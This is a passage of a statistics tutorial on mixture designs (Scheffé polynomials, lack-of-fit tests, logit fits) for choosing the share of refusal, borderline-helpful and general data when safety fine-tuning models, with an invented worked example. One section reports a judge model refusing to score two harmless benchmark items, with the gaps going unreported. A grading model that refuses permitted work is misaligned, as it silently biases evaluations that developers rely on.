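An *extreme-vertices design* starts from the corners of whatever shape remains. JMP describes a procedure for finding them, called XVERT, which is short enough to do by hand here. General data has the widest range, so it is left until last. The other two components each go to their lower and upper limits, which gives four combinations, and general data fills the remainder:

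- 5% refusals and 5% borderline-helpful leave 90% general.
- 50% refusals and 5% borderline-helpful leave 45% general.
- 5% refusals and 30% borderline-helpful leave 65% general.
- 50% refusals and 30% borderline-helpful leave 20% general, which is below the 30% floor.

The last combination has too little general data. Raising it to 30% means taking 10 percentage points from either refusals, which gives a blend of 40/30/30, or borderline-helpful answers, which gives 50/20/30. Both blends are within the limits, so the region has five corners. The design then adds points such as the midpoints of the edges and the average of the corners, which is 30% refusals, 18% borderline-helpful answers and 52% general data.

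Limits can also contradict each other. ReliaSoft's *Mixture Design* gives the example of a fruit punch whose minimum amounts of juice add up to 4.7 litres, although the recipe makes only 3.8 litres. More often, a limit is redundant. If at least 5% of the data must be borderline-helpful and at least 30% general, refusals can't exceed 65%, so an upper limit of 80% on refusals has no effect. You can easily catch both problems by checking each limit against the sum of the others.

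Squeo and colleagues advise keeping the region regular where possible, because the standard designs then apply. For irregular regions, they recommend using a computer to choose the runs. For a first experiment, I would be reluctant to add an upper limit without a firm reason, such as a shortage of data.

### Share or total amount

Mixture designs rest on the assumption that the response depends on the proportions of the components and not on the total amount, as stated in *What is a mixture design?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Anderson and colleagues phrase this as a question for the experimenter: "If I double everything, will I get a different result?" A glass of sangria tastes the same as a carafe of it, but doubling the amount of primer paint hides more of the wall.

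In fine-tuning, the proportion of safety examples and their number probably both matter. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models on fixed datasets for up to twelve passes. Further passes could reduce over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests, though not steadily. The blend stayed the same throughout, so proportions alone can't explain the change. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, the same safety examples had less effect as the amount of general data grew, so the number of safety examples can't fully explain their effect either.

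Piepel and Cornell dealt with this in 1985 by adding the total amount, $A$, to the equation. Hasan and Ahmed (2024), in *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments*, give the simplest version of their *mixture-amount model*, which for three components is

$$E(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\gamma_i^0x_i+A\sum_{i=1}^{3}\gamma_i^1x_i.$$

Here $E(y)$ is the expected response, and the superscripts are labels, not powers. If the three $\gamma_i^1$ are all zero, only proportions matter. If they are equal but not zero, then because the proportions sum to 1, a larger dataset shifts the expected response of every blend by the same amount, and the best blend does not change. If they differ, the best blend can change with dataset size.

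An alternative, the *component-amount model*, uses the counts $a_i=x_iA$ directly:

$$E(y)=\alpha_0+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_ia_i.$$

If we substitute $x_iA$ for $a_i$ and write $\alpha_0$ as $\sum\alpha_0x_i$, this becomes the mixture-amount model with all three $\gamma_i^0$ equal to $\alpha_0$. The idea that only counts matter is therefore a special case of that model, and a developer can test it. The constant $\alpha_0$ is the response with no fine-tuning data, so a developer can measure it by evaluating the starting model, without any training.

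Adding the amount makes the experiment much larger. Hasan and Ahmed describe a study in which ten blends of three hormones, each at three doses, required 30 groups of mice. The quadratic mixture-amount model for three components has 18 terms, against 6 when the amount is fixed. A developer who only wants to know whether shares or counts matter more can start with three runs:

| Run | Refusals | Other data | Total | Refusal share |
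|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| C | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

If A behaves like B, the share matters more, and if A behaves like C, the count does. With the same number of passes, B and C train for twice as many steps as A, so a fourth run that gives A twice the passes would help separate the effects of data and training time.

Most teams can avoid having to determine whether results depend on each component's share of the data or its number of examples by fixing the total at the size they will use for the final model. Each count is then the share times a constant, so both explanations predict the same best blend. The distinction matters when a team experiments on 2,000 examples to choose a blend for 50,000.

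The developer also has to decide whether to measure proportions by example or by token. The two can differ widely because refusals tend to be short. If a refusal averages 50 tokens and a general answer 300, a dataset with equal numbers of each is 50% refusals by example but only 14% by token. Either unit works if every run uses it, but the training code should average the loss over the same unit. Some programs average over examples and others over tokens, which changes how much the refusals influence training.

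Finally, the developer should shuffle the components together in the same way in every run, because training on refusals first and general data afterwards would be a different experiment. Hasan and Ahmed study mixtures in which the order of addition matters, and including order increases their basic three-component design from 10 runs to 21.

### Learning rate and model size

Other settings, which statisticians call *process variables*, can also interact with the blend. According to *Sliced Space-filling Design with Mixtures* (2025), the most common design tests combinations of these settings at every blend. In ReliaSoft's example of burger patties, testing seven blends of beef, pork and lamb at two cooking temperatures and two cooking times takes 28 runs.

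For fine-tuning, let $z=-1$ stand for a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and $z=+1$ for a high one. This $z$ has nothing to do with the pseudo-components above. A *mixture-process model* multiplies the equation for the blend by an equation for the process variable:

$$E(y)=\sum_i\beta_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j+z\Big(\sum_i\delta_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}x_ix_j\Big).$$

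The second half describes how the learning rate changes the effect of the blend. If all the $\delta_i$ are equal and the $\delta_{ij}$ are zero, the learning rate shifts the predicted result by the same amount for every blend, so a developer can tune the learning rate separately. Otherwise, the best blend at one learning rate may not be the best at another.

Model size can replace learning rate as $z$, with $z=-1$ for a small proxy model and $z=+1$ for the full model. If the same condition holds, the blends rank in the same order on both models. Mao and Du propose this extension for pretraining but have not tested it.

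For three components, this equation has 12 terms, so 12 runs would leave nothing for estimating error. ReliaSoft's full patty model has the same problem, with 28 terms for 28 blend-and-process combinations. Stat-Ease's *Additional Mixture Design Topics* says that such crossed models contain far more terms than experimenters need, and recommends a smaller one by Kowalski, Cornell and Vining. With a small budget, it is probably better to fix a reasonable learning rate at the start and repeat the best two or three blends at another rate at the end.

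### How many test prompts

Suppose a model would refuse a fraction $p$ of all legitimate requests of some kind, and a developer tests it on $n$ of them, chosen at random. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model refuses request $i$ and 0 if it answers. The average of $Y_i$ is $p$. Since $Y_i^2=Y_i$, its variance is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The variance of an average of $n$ independent results is the variance of one result divided by $n$, so the standard error of the measured rate is

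$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a measured over-refusal rate of 10%, this gives:

| Test prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.5 points | 2–33% |
| 34 | 5.1 points | 4–24% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 7–15% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 8–12% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which never gives a lower limit below zero, whereas the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" can. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Prompts that paraphrase one another provide less information than the formula assumes, because their results aren't independent.

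On the 184 legitimate prompts in Manacá's final test, the 95% interval for v4's over-refusal rate is 5.8% to 14.3%. This interval is narrow enough to show that v4 is a reasonable model, but not to choose between blends whose rates differ by three percentage points.

Every blend should be tested on the same prompts, so that an unusually hard set affects all of them alike. The developer can then compare two models with McNemar's test, which uses the prompts on which they disagree. Models with the same refusal rate can still disagree on many prompts. For example, v4 and another Portuguese model, Tucano2-qwen, each refused 17 of the 184 legitimate prompts, with no prompts in common.

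The test prompts must also stay out of the training data. A leak would do more harm than usual in a mixture experiment, because blends with more of the component containing the leaked prompts would score better simply from having trained the model on them. Menezes and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences shared between the training data and the tests, and found none in their safety and over-refusal tests.

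### Variation between training runs

Testing a trained model on more prompts measures that model more accurately, but it doesn't show whether training again on the same blend would produce a similar one. The random seed changes the order of the training batches and the starting values of the model's parameters (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). Comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning is expensive.

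A few recent safety studies have measured how much results vary between seeds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks with three seeds and reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in the success rate of attacks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five seeds and found a wider spread. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a general instruction dataset.

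Over-refusal may be a noisier response than unsafe answers. *Safety for Whom?* compares two seeds for each of three recipes on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Unsafe answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, but over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, differed by up to 8 points. These are the largest gaps among many comparisons, so typical gaps are smaller, but 8 points is more than the rise in over-refusal at the end of Manacá's sweep.

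The two kinds of error combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{r}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $r$ is the number of models trained on the blend. Take $\sigma=2.5$ points and 10% over-refusal. With one model and 34 prompts, the error is 5.7 points. With 1,000 prompts it falls to 2.7, but with 10,000 it is still 2.5. Training a second model and keeping the 1,000 prompts brings it down to 2.0. A developer should therefore get several hundred prompts first and then spend money on repeated training.

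Answers to the same prompt can also vary if the model picks its words at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which removes most of the variation. If users will get sampled answers, it is better to test at the temperature they will use and average several answers per prompt.

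*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) illustrates all these errors at once. The researchers trained and tested the same configuration twice, with random sampling and only ten prompts. The refusal rate was 20% the first time and 40% the second, a difference of two answers.

### Replicates and run order

A *replicate* is a second run on the same blend. It must repeat the training, since testing the same model twice would miss the variation between seeds. If the final dataset will be a fresh draw from a larger pool, the replicate should use a fresh draw too, since the choice of examples may explain much of the difference between repeated runs of one blend in Dou and Yang.

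Replicating every blend would double the cost. Anderson and colleagues recommend replicating at least three blends, and preferably four. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two results for blend $k$, then $K$ replicated blends give

$$s^2=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k^2$$

as an estimate of the variance of a single run. The estimate is rough. With four pairs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. It also assumes similar noise at every blend, which isn't quite true of refusal rates, because the binomial error is larger near 50% than near 5%. It helps to replicate some blends with high expected over-refusal and some with low.

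Replicates also help to show whether the fitted equation has the wrong shape. ReliaSoft analyses a punch experiment with ten blends and three replicates of each. The blend averages differed from the fitted surface by far more than the variation between replicates could explain, with a variance ratio of 7.9, so the quadratic equation was too simple. Without replicates, these differences could have been mistaken for noise.

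When two conditions share seeds, a developer can compare them seed by seed. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does this for two ways of labelling preference data, using five seeds. On one test set, the average difference in refusals was 5.11 points, and the five differences had a standard deviation of 0.34. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus $2.776\times0.34/\sqrt5$, or 0.42 points, so the difference is very unlikely to come from seed variation alone. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread.

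The runs should happen in random order. Anderson and colleagues describe this as insurance against "lurking variables", such as a furnace warming up. In fine-tuning, the equivalent might be a software update or a new version of the judge model. If a team runs the mixtures in order from 5% refusals to 65% and the judge changes halfway, any resulting shift in scores will look like an effect of refusals. Saving all the answers and grading them together at the end avoids this problem with the judge, but software updates could still affect the results.

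### When the judge refuses

The model that grades the answers may have safety training of its own. Menezes and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to score answers to a Portuguese benchmark with six safety items. Claude refused to score two of them, whatever the tested model had written, and the software averaged only the other four. The reports didn't show that any scores were missing, and the team found the same gap in all eight of its old files.

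The judge refused the same two items for every model, so the comparison was still fair, though it covered fewer prompts. It would be worse if a judge refused mainly when the answer was harmful. If a model gives 20 unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests and the judge declines to score 10 of those 20, the measured rate is 10 out of 190, or 5.3%, when the true rate is 10%. Blends that produce more harmful answers would benefit most from this error. Menezes and colleagues recommend recording the judge's refusals for each item. A person can then grade the missing answers, which are usually few.

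The judge's instructions and the maximum response length also matter. Menezes and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which changing the judge's prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. In their own tests, a limit of 512 tokens cut off as many as 32% of some models' responses, so they had to generate all the responses again with a limit of 1,024.

### What to fix before the first run

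NIST lists six steps for planning a mixture experiment, from defining the objective to choosing a design. For fine-tuning data, a developer should be able to write down the following before training anything:

1. The goal in numbers, such as the lowest over-refusal among blends with unsafe compliance below 3%, and the largest acceptable loss of general ability.
2. The datasets in each component, their ratio, and the rule for drawing examples from them.
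3. The total size of the dataset, and whether shares count examples or tokens.
4. The lower and upper limit on each share, with the reason for it.
5. The starting model, learning rate, number of passes and method of shuffling.
6. The test prompts for each response, ideally several hundred, plus a separate set for checking the final choice.
7. The temperature, maximum answer length, judge model, judge instructions and treatment of answers that the judge won't score.
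8. The equation to fit, and a set of blends large enough to fit it and to test whether it fits.
9. The blends to replicate, the seeds, and a random order for all the runs.

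## Lattice and centroid designs, and the polynomial fitted to them

A developer who has fixed the components, limits and measurements still has to choose which blends to run and which equation to fit. In his 1958 paper, *Experiments with Mixtures*, Henry Scheffé combined these choices by pairing a grid of blends with a polynomial that has as many terms as the grid has points, so an experimenter can find every coefficient by simple arithmetic. Statisticians still use the grid and the polynomial, usually with a few extra runs to check that the polynomial has the right form.

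### Where the runs go

A *simplex-lattice design* spaces its runs evenly. NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* defines the {q, m} lattice as every blend of q components whose shares are multiples of 1/m. In the {3, 2} lattice, each share is 0, ½ or 1, which gives the three corners of the triangle and the midpoints of its sides. The {3, 3} lattice uses thirds and has ten blends.

To count the blends, imagine handing out m equal units of data among q components. Put the units in a row and place q − 1 dividers among them to mark where one component ends and the next begins. There are q + m − 1 positions in the row, and choosing which of them hold units fixes the blend, so the number of blends is

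$$\binom{q+m-1}{m}=\frac{(q+m-1)!}{m!\,(q-1)!}.$$

The {3, 2} lattice has 6 points. The {3, 20} lattice, which contains every blend of three components in steps of 5 percentage points, has 231.

Scheffé added the *simplex-centroid design* in 1963. It has one blend for each non-empty subset of the $q$ components, mixed in equal shares, so there are $2^q-1$ blends. With three components, these are the points of the {3, 2} lattice plus the centre of the triangle.

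| Components | {q, 2} lattice | {q, 3} lattice | Centroid design | Terms in a quadratic | Terms in a special cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 36 | 120 | 255 | 36 | 92 |
| 17 | 153 | 969 | 131,071 | 153 | 833 |

A fine-tuning team can feasibly run any of these designs with three components. With eight, it needs at least 36 runs to fit a quadratic, without repeats, and the centroid design requires too many runs to be feasible.

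The position of the runs can matter more than their number. The nine blends that the Manacá team tried lie on two lines through the general-instructions corner, one with 10.6 refusals for every helpful answer and the other with 5.5. If $x_1$ is the share of refusals and $x_2$ the share of helpful answers, the expression $(x_1-10.6x_2)(x_1-5.5x_2)$ is zero at all nine blends. Adding any multiple of it to a fitted quadratic surface therefore leaves the fit unchanged but alters the predictions everywhere off the two lines. Nine runs in those positions can't determine a quadratic surface, whereas the six runs of the {3, 2} lattice can. The team wasn't trying to fit one, but a developer who wants predictions away from those lines would need new runs.

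NIST warns that almost all points in the standard designs are on the boundary of the triangle, where at least one component is missing. If the developer has set lower limits and works in pseudo-components (shares of the part of the dataset left after those limits are met), a boundary blend has at least one component at its minimum. The developer will probably end up using a blend somewhere inside the triangle, so NIST recommends adding interior points.

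### Why the equation has no intercept

An ordinary linear equation for three components would be

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_3.$$

This model has one coefficient too many. Raising $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ by 5 each raises every prediction by exactly 5, because the shares sum to 1, and lowering $\beta_0$ by 5 cancels the change. The two sets of coefficients therefore fit any data equally well.

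The solution is to multiply $\beta_0$ by $x_1+x_2+x_3$, which equals 1 and so changes nothing. Jiang, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Constructing K—optimal designs for different Scheffé models*, go through the algebra. The intercept gets absorbed into the other coefficients:

$$y=(\beta_0+\beta_1)x_1+(\beta_0+\beta_2)x_2+(\beta_0+\beta_3)x_3.$$

The squared terms in a quadratic equation are redundant for a similar reason. Since $x_1=1-x_2-x_3$,

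$$x_1^2=x_1(1-x_2-x_3)=x_1-x_1x_2-x_1x_3,$$

so the other terms can do the work of $x_1^2$. An ordinary quadratic in three variables has ten terms, and this leaves six. The result is the quadratic *Scheffé polynomial*:

$$E(y)=\sum_i\beta_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

With only the linear terms, the surface over the triangle is flat, and each $\beta_i$ is its height at corner $i$. Each $\beta_{ij}$ bends the surface, most strongly along the side between corners $i$ and $j$. The *special cubic* adds a term for each set of three components, $\beta_{123}x_1x_2x_3$. This term is zero whenever one of the three is missing, so it raises or lowers the middle of the triangle without changing the sides.

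The full cubic also has terms such as $x_1x_2(x_1-x_2)$, which make the curve along a side lopsided. It has ten terms for three components, so fitting it takes at least ten different blends. Draper and Pukelsheim, in *Mixture models based on homogeneous polynomials*, show that the special cubic is a sensible simplification even when the polynomial is written in a form quite different from Scheffé's.

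### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show the calculations. They assume a developer requires at least 5% refusals, 5% borderline-helpful answers and 30% general instructions, which limits the mixtures to the smaller triangle. The pseudo-components $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the shares of the remaining 60% that go to refusals, borderline-helpful answers and general instructions, respectively.

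| $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | Real blend (refusals / borderline / general) | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 65 / 5 / 30 | 50% | 1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 5 / 65 / 30 | 4% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 14% | 38% |
| ½, ½, 0 | 35 / 35 / 30 | 15% | 4% |
| ½, 0, ½ | 35 / 5 / 60 | 24% | 5% |
| 0, ½, ½ | 5 / 35 / 60 | 7% | 32% |

The coefficients $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are simply the results at the corners. To find the others, write $y_{ij}$ for the result at the midpoint between corners $i$ and $j$. There, $z_i=z_j=\tfrac12$, so the quadratic becomes

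$$y_{ij}=\tfrac12y_i+\tfrac12y_j+\tfrac14\beta_{ij},$$

and therefore

$$\beta_{ij}=4y_{ij}-2(y_i+y_j).$$

For over-refusal, $\beta_{12}=4\times15-2(50+4)=-48$. The same calculation for the other pairs gives

$$\text{over-refusal}=50z_1+4z_2+14z_3-48z_1z_2-32z_1z_3-8z_2z_3,$$

$$\text{unsafe compliance}=z_1+30z_2+38z_3-46z_1z_2-58z_1z_3-8z_2z_3.$$

### What the coefficients mean

Because $z_1z_2$ is never more than ¼, a coefficient of −48 can lower over-refusal by at most 12 points. It does so at the midpoint, where the rate is 15% and the average of the two corners is 27%. The negative coefficients here are desirable because lower is better for both responses, whereas positive ones would be desirable for a response such as accuracy.

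A favourable coefficient means that the developer gives up less than expected by moving away from the borderline-helpful corner, but the mixture need not beat both of its ingredients. The midpoint refuses 15% of legitimate requests, compared with 4% at that corner, while unsafe compliance falls from 30% at the corner to 4% at the midpoint.

The formula can also be applied to the real results of Li and colleagues, who tested two pure datasets and an even split. With two components, each response has only one interaction coefficient. It is −41 for unsafe compliance and −38 for over-refusal, about the size of the large coefficients in the invented example.

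Such coefficients do not necessarily show that the two kinds of data interact. Eliminating the squared terms moves their coefficients into the $\beta_{ij}$, so curvature from one component alone looks like a joint effect of two. The *Mixture Design Primer* by Anderson, Whitcomb and Bezener (2023) warns readers never to call $\beta_{ij}$ an interaction in front of specialists, who use the term "nonlinear blending".

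Suppose unsafe compliance depended only on refusals and contained the term $50z_1^2$, meaning that the first refusals help a lot and later ones help less. Substituting for $z_1^2$ turns this into $50z_1-50z_1z_2-50z_1z_3$. Both coefficients that involve refusals would be −50, and $\beta_{23}$ would be zero. In the example they are −46, −58 and −8, which is close enough that diminishing returns from refusals could explain all of it. (I will keep calling $\beta_{ij}$ an interaction coefficient, because most software does.)

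The same ambiguity affects the one published use of these polynomials on language-model data. Mao and Du fitted them to the results of 512 small pretraining runs, with validation loss as the response. As a group, the 136 interaction terms improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. A penalised fit, which drops weak terms, kept 63 of them, 51 of which were negative. A negative term means that the pair gave a lower loss than its separate contributions would predict. The four strongest terms paired web text with scientific papers, biomedical articles, court opinions and source code. Mao and Du conclude that web text complements these domains. That may be right, but diminishing returns from web text would also produce negative coefficients with all its partners. The difference matters when deciding which data to collect next, but not when choosing a blend, because the predictions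 are the same under both explanations.

Coefficients also depend on the units and the form of the equation. If the developer enters shares as percentages of the free part, −48 becomes −0.0048, and if the equation uses the real shares instead of pseudo-components, it becomes −133. Draper and Pukelsheim replace each $\beta_iz_i$ with a squared term, which changes the coefficients but not the predictions. In their version, the coefficient for refusals and borderline-helpful answers would be 3, and a straight line between the two corners would give 27 instead of zero. Comparing different programs' predictions at a few blends is safer than comparing their coefficients.

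### How precise the estimates are

Let $\sigma$ be the run error, the standard deviation of the result when a developer trains and tests the same blend again. The errors in different runs are independent, so the variance of $4y_{ij}-2y_i-2y_j$ is $(16+4+4)\sigma^2$, and

$$\text{SE}(\beta_{ij})=\sqrt{24}\,\sigma\approx4.9\sigma.$$

With $\sigma=2.5$ percentage points, the standard error is 12.2. The coefficient of −48 is almost four standard errors from zero and the −32 is 2.6 standard errors away, but the −8 is only 0.7 away, so noise could easily explain it.

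This assumes that the developer knows $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is estimated from four pairs of replicates, the 95% margin grows from 1.96 to 2.776 standard errors, which is 34 points, and a coefficient of −32 can no longer be distinguished from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true coefficient of −8, the developer would need about 18 runs of every blend. That would waste compute, since a coefficient of −8 changes over-refusal by at most 2 points.

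Predictions are much more precise than coefficients. If we put $z_1=z_2=z_3=\tfrac13$ into the quadratic and collect the results, the prediction for the centre is

$$\hat y_c=\tfrac49(y_{12}+y_{13}+y_{23})-\tfrac19(y_1+y_2+y_3).$$

The prediction at the centre has variance $(3\times\tfrac{16}{81}+3\times\tfrac1{81})\sigma^2=0.63\sigma^2$, so its standard error is $0.79\sigma$, or 2.0 points. Although the developer hasn't trained a model at the centre, the prediction is more precise than a single run there would be, because it combines six runs. This is only true if the quadratic has the right shape.

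NIST works through a real example in which the noise is small. Product developers blended polyethylene, polystyrene and polypropylene into yarn and measured how far it stretched, with two observations at each corner of the {3, 2} lattice and three at each midpoint. This is a reasonable split of 15 observations because errors at the midpoints affect $\beta_{ij}$ more than errors at the corners. The three interaction coefficients were 19.0, 11.4 and −9.6, each with a standard error of 2.6, so all three are clearly different from zero. Polyethylene blended with either of the other two stretches further than the average of the ingredients, while polystyrene with polypropylene stretches less.

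The yarn output also lists a tiny p-value next to every linear coefficient. These p-values are easy to misread, because they show only that yarn made from one material stretches by more than zero. In a fine-tuning experiment, the equivalent would be showing that a model trained on the refusal-heavy corner sometimes refuses. To learn whether the blend matters, a developer has to test whether the linear coefficients differ from one another and whether the interaction coefficients are zero.

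### A seventh run at the centre

In the invented example, the quadratic predicts 12.9% over-refusal and 10.6% unsafe compliance at the centre, where the mixture is 25% refusals, 25% borderline-helpful answers and 50% general instructions. Suppose the developer now trains a model on that mixture and measures 13% over-refusal and 6% unsafe compliance.

The prediction for over-refusal was almost exactly right. Unsafe compliance is 4.6 points lower than predicted, and it helps to look at the results in order of $z_1$, the refusal pseudo-component:

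| $z_1$ | Refusals in the real blend | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30–38% |
| ⅓ | 25% | 6% |
| ½ | 35% | 4–5% |
| 1 | 65% | 1% |

Most of the improvement has happened by the time refusals reach 25%, and adding more helps little, a pattern called *saturation*. A quadratic can't drop steeply and then run almost level, because its slope changes at a constant rate. It therefore falls too slowly at first and overestimates unsafe compliance at 25% refusals. Real models can also saturate, as they did in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues.

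A special cubic can absorb the gap. At the centre, $z_1z_2z_3=\tfrac1{27}$, so the new coefficient is 27 times the difference between the measured and predicted values:

$$\beta_{123}=27(6-10.56)\approx-123.$$

For over-refusal it is only 3. The special cubic now matches all seven results, but with seven coefficients it would have matched any seven results. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the equation predicts other blends correctly.

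The gap may be due to chance. The difference between a new run and the prediction has a standard error of $\sqrt{1+0.63}\,\sigma$, or 3.2 points if $\sigma=2.5$. A gap of 4.6 points is then only 1.4 standard errors, and a gap that large happens by chance about one time in seven. If the standard deviation of unsafe compliance between runs is only 1 point, which is plausible for some models, the gap is 3.6 standard errors and the quadratic is almost certainly wrong. The developer therefore needs to know how much results vary between runs before deciding whether to change the equation.

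### Testing for lack of fit

A *lack-of-fit test* makes this comparison for the whole design. It asks whether the results miss the fitted surface by more than repeated runs of one blend miss each other. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* gives the formulas. Suppose there are $n$ runs on $n_u$ different blends, and the equation has $p$ coefficients. The replicates provide an estimate of the noise that doesn't involve the equation at all:

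$$\hat\sigma_r^2=\frac{1}{n-n_u}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$th run on blend $i$, and $\bar y_i$ is the average for that blend. The second estimate uses the distance from each average to the fitted value $\hat y_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of runs on the blend:

$$\hat\sigma_m^2=\frac{1}{n_u-p}\sum_{i}n_i(\bar y_i-\hat y_i)^2.$$

If the equation is right, $\hat\sigma_m^2$ and $\hat\sigma_r^2$ estimate the same noise, so their ratio $L=\hat\sigma_m^2/\hat\sigma_r^2$ should be around 1. If the equation has the wrong shape, $\hat\sigma_m^2$ will tend to be larger. The equation fails if $L$ exceeds a cutoff, usually chosen so that a correct equation fails 5% of the time. The developer takes this cutoff from the F distribution with $n_u-p$ and $n-n_u$ degrees of freedom.

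Suppose the developer runs all seven blends twice, and the unsafe compliance figures above are the averages. Then $n=14$, $n_u=7$ and $p=6$. Refitting the quadratic to all seven averages spreads the 4.6-point gap among them and gives $\hat\sigma_m^2=25.5$. The cutoff for $L$ with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom is 5.59. For the same averages, the quadratic passes if the replicates give $\hat\sigma_r=2.5$, because $L=25.5/6.25=4.1$, but fails if they give $\hat\sigma_r=1.5$, because $L=25.5/2.25=11.3$.

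The lack-of-fit test needs replicates and more distinct blends than coefficients. JMP omits the lack-of-fit report when there are no replicates or when the equation has as many coefficients as there are observations. The yarn experiment had plenty of replicates, but it had only six blends for six coefficients, so the test can't be used on its quadratic. The quadratic explained 95% of the variation, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts blends of all three plastics, because the developers never made one.

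Anderson and colleagues describe a beer experiment with a more useful layout. Three tasters rated mixtures of a wheat beer, a cheap lager and a black lager. The design had the seven centroid blends plus three *axial check blends*, each halfway between the centre and a corner. Four blends appeared twice, so each taster had 14 servings. A linear equation failed the lack-of-fit test at the 10% level, but the quadratic passed. All six scores for the half-and-half mixture of the two lagers fell below the linear equation's prediction.

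The same layout would take 14 fine-tuning runs, which many teams can afford, but the test wouldn't be very sensitive. With ten blends, four replicates and a quadratic, it has 4 and 4 degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 6.39, so it would reject the quadratic only if the variation around the surface were more than six times the noise. Passing would show only that the quadratic isn't grossly wrong. NIST also recommends plotting the differences between the results and the predictions, because a plot can show where the equation fails. In the invented example, the obvious choice would be to plot them against the share of refusals.

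### Where polynomials fail for rates

Scheffé's polynomials can take any value, but a rate has to be between 0% and 100%. On the side of the triangle between refusals and general instructions, the example's quadratic for unsafe compliance at $z_1=0.7$ gives

$$0.7+38\times0.3-58\times0.7\times0.3=-0.08\%.$$

The fitted curve falls to −0.9% at $z_1=0.82$ and then rises, which would mean that adding more refusals beyond that point makes the model less safe. The data support neither the negative value nor the rise. Both result from fitting a parabola through 38%, 5% and 1%.

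This happens at a realistic blend. On that side, $z_1=0.7$ corresponds to 47% refusals, 5% borderline-helpful answers and 48% general instructions, which is close to the blend of Manacá's final version. Developers want low unsafe compliance, so they will look at the blends where the polynomial is most likely to go below zero.

The special cubic doesn't help on the sides, where its extra term is zero, and it creates a new problem inside the triangle. The term that corrects the centre also lowers the predictions for nearby blends. At the axial check blend nearest the refusal corner, the quadratic predicts 0.2% and the special cubic predicts −2.1%.

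Polynomials also handle thresholds badly. If over-refusal stayed low until refusals reached 40% of the data and then jumped, a quadratic would smooth the jump into a gentle slope and predict a rise well before 40%. Mao and Du acknowledge that their polynomial may be too restrictive if thresholds or higher-order effects dominate, and their comparison suggests that it does miss something. They ranked 256 held-out blends by predicted loss, on models of the same size as those used for fitting. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.90 for the linear polynomial, 0.94 for the quadratic and 0.99 for LightGBM, a machine-learning method based on many decision trees. However, they had 512 runs to train LightGBM on. A developer with a dozen runs has to assume a simple shape, and so needs a way to choose a better one and notice when it is wrong.

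**A logit scale.** The usual way to keep predictions between 0% and 100% is to fit the polynomial to the *logit* of the rate, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the predictions back. On this scale, going from 2% to 1% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 33%, so the curve flattens as it approaches zero. Fitting the quadratic to the logits of the six original results for unsafe compliance gives:

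| Blend ($z_1, z_2, z_3$) | Quadratic | Special cubic | Quadratic on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (measured: 6%) | 10.6% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | −0.1% | −0.1% | 2.4% |
| ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | 0.2% | −2.1% | 2.5% |

The special cubic matches the result at the centre only because it was fitted to that result. The logit version was fitted without it, yet still halves the error there and gives sensible predictions elsewhere.

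Much of the apparent interaction disappears on the logit scale. Averaging 50% and 4% over-refusal gives 27% if we average the percentages but 17% if we average the logits, which is close to the 15% at the midpoint. So the coefficient of −48, which was almost four standard errors from zero, comes mostly from working in percentage points. The midpoint blend still gives the developer 15% over-refusal, which is what matters for choosing a blend. The results of Li and colleagues depend less on the scale. Averaging the logits of their two extremes gives 8.3% unsafe compliance and 34.9% over-refusal, and the even split did better on both, with 4.4% and 27.7%.

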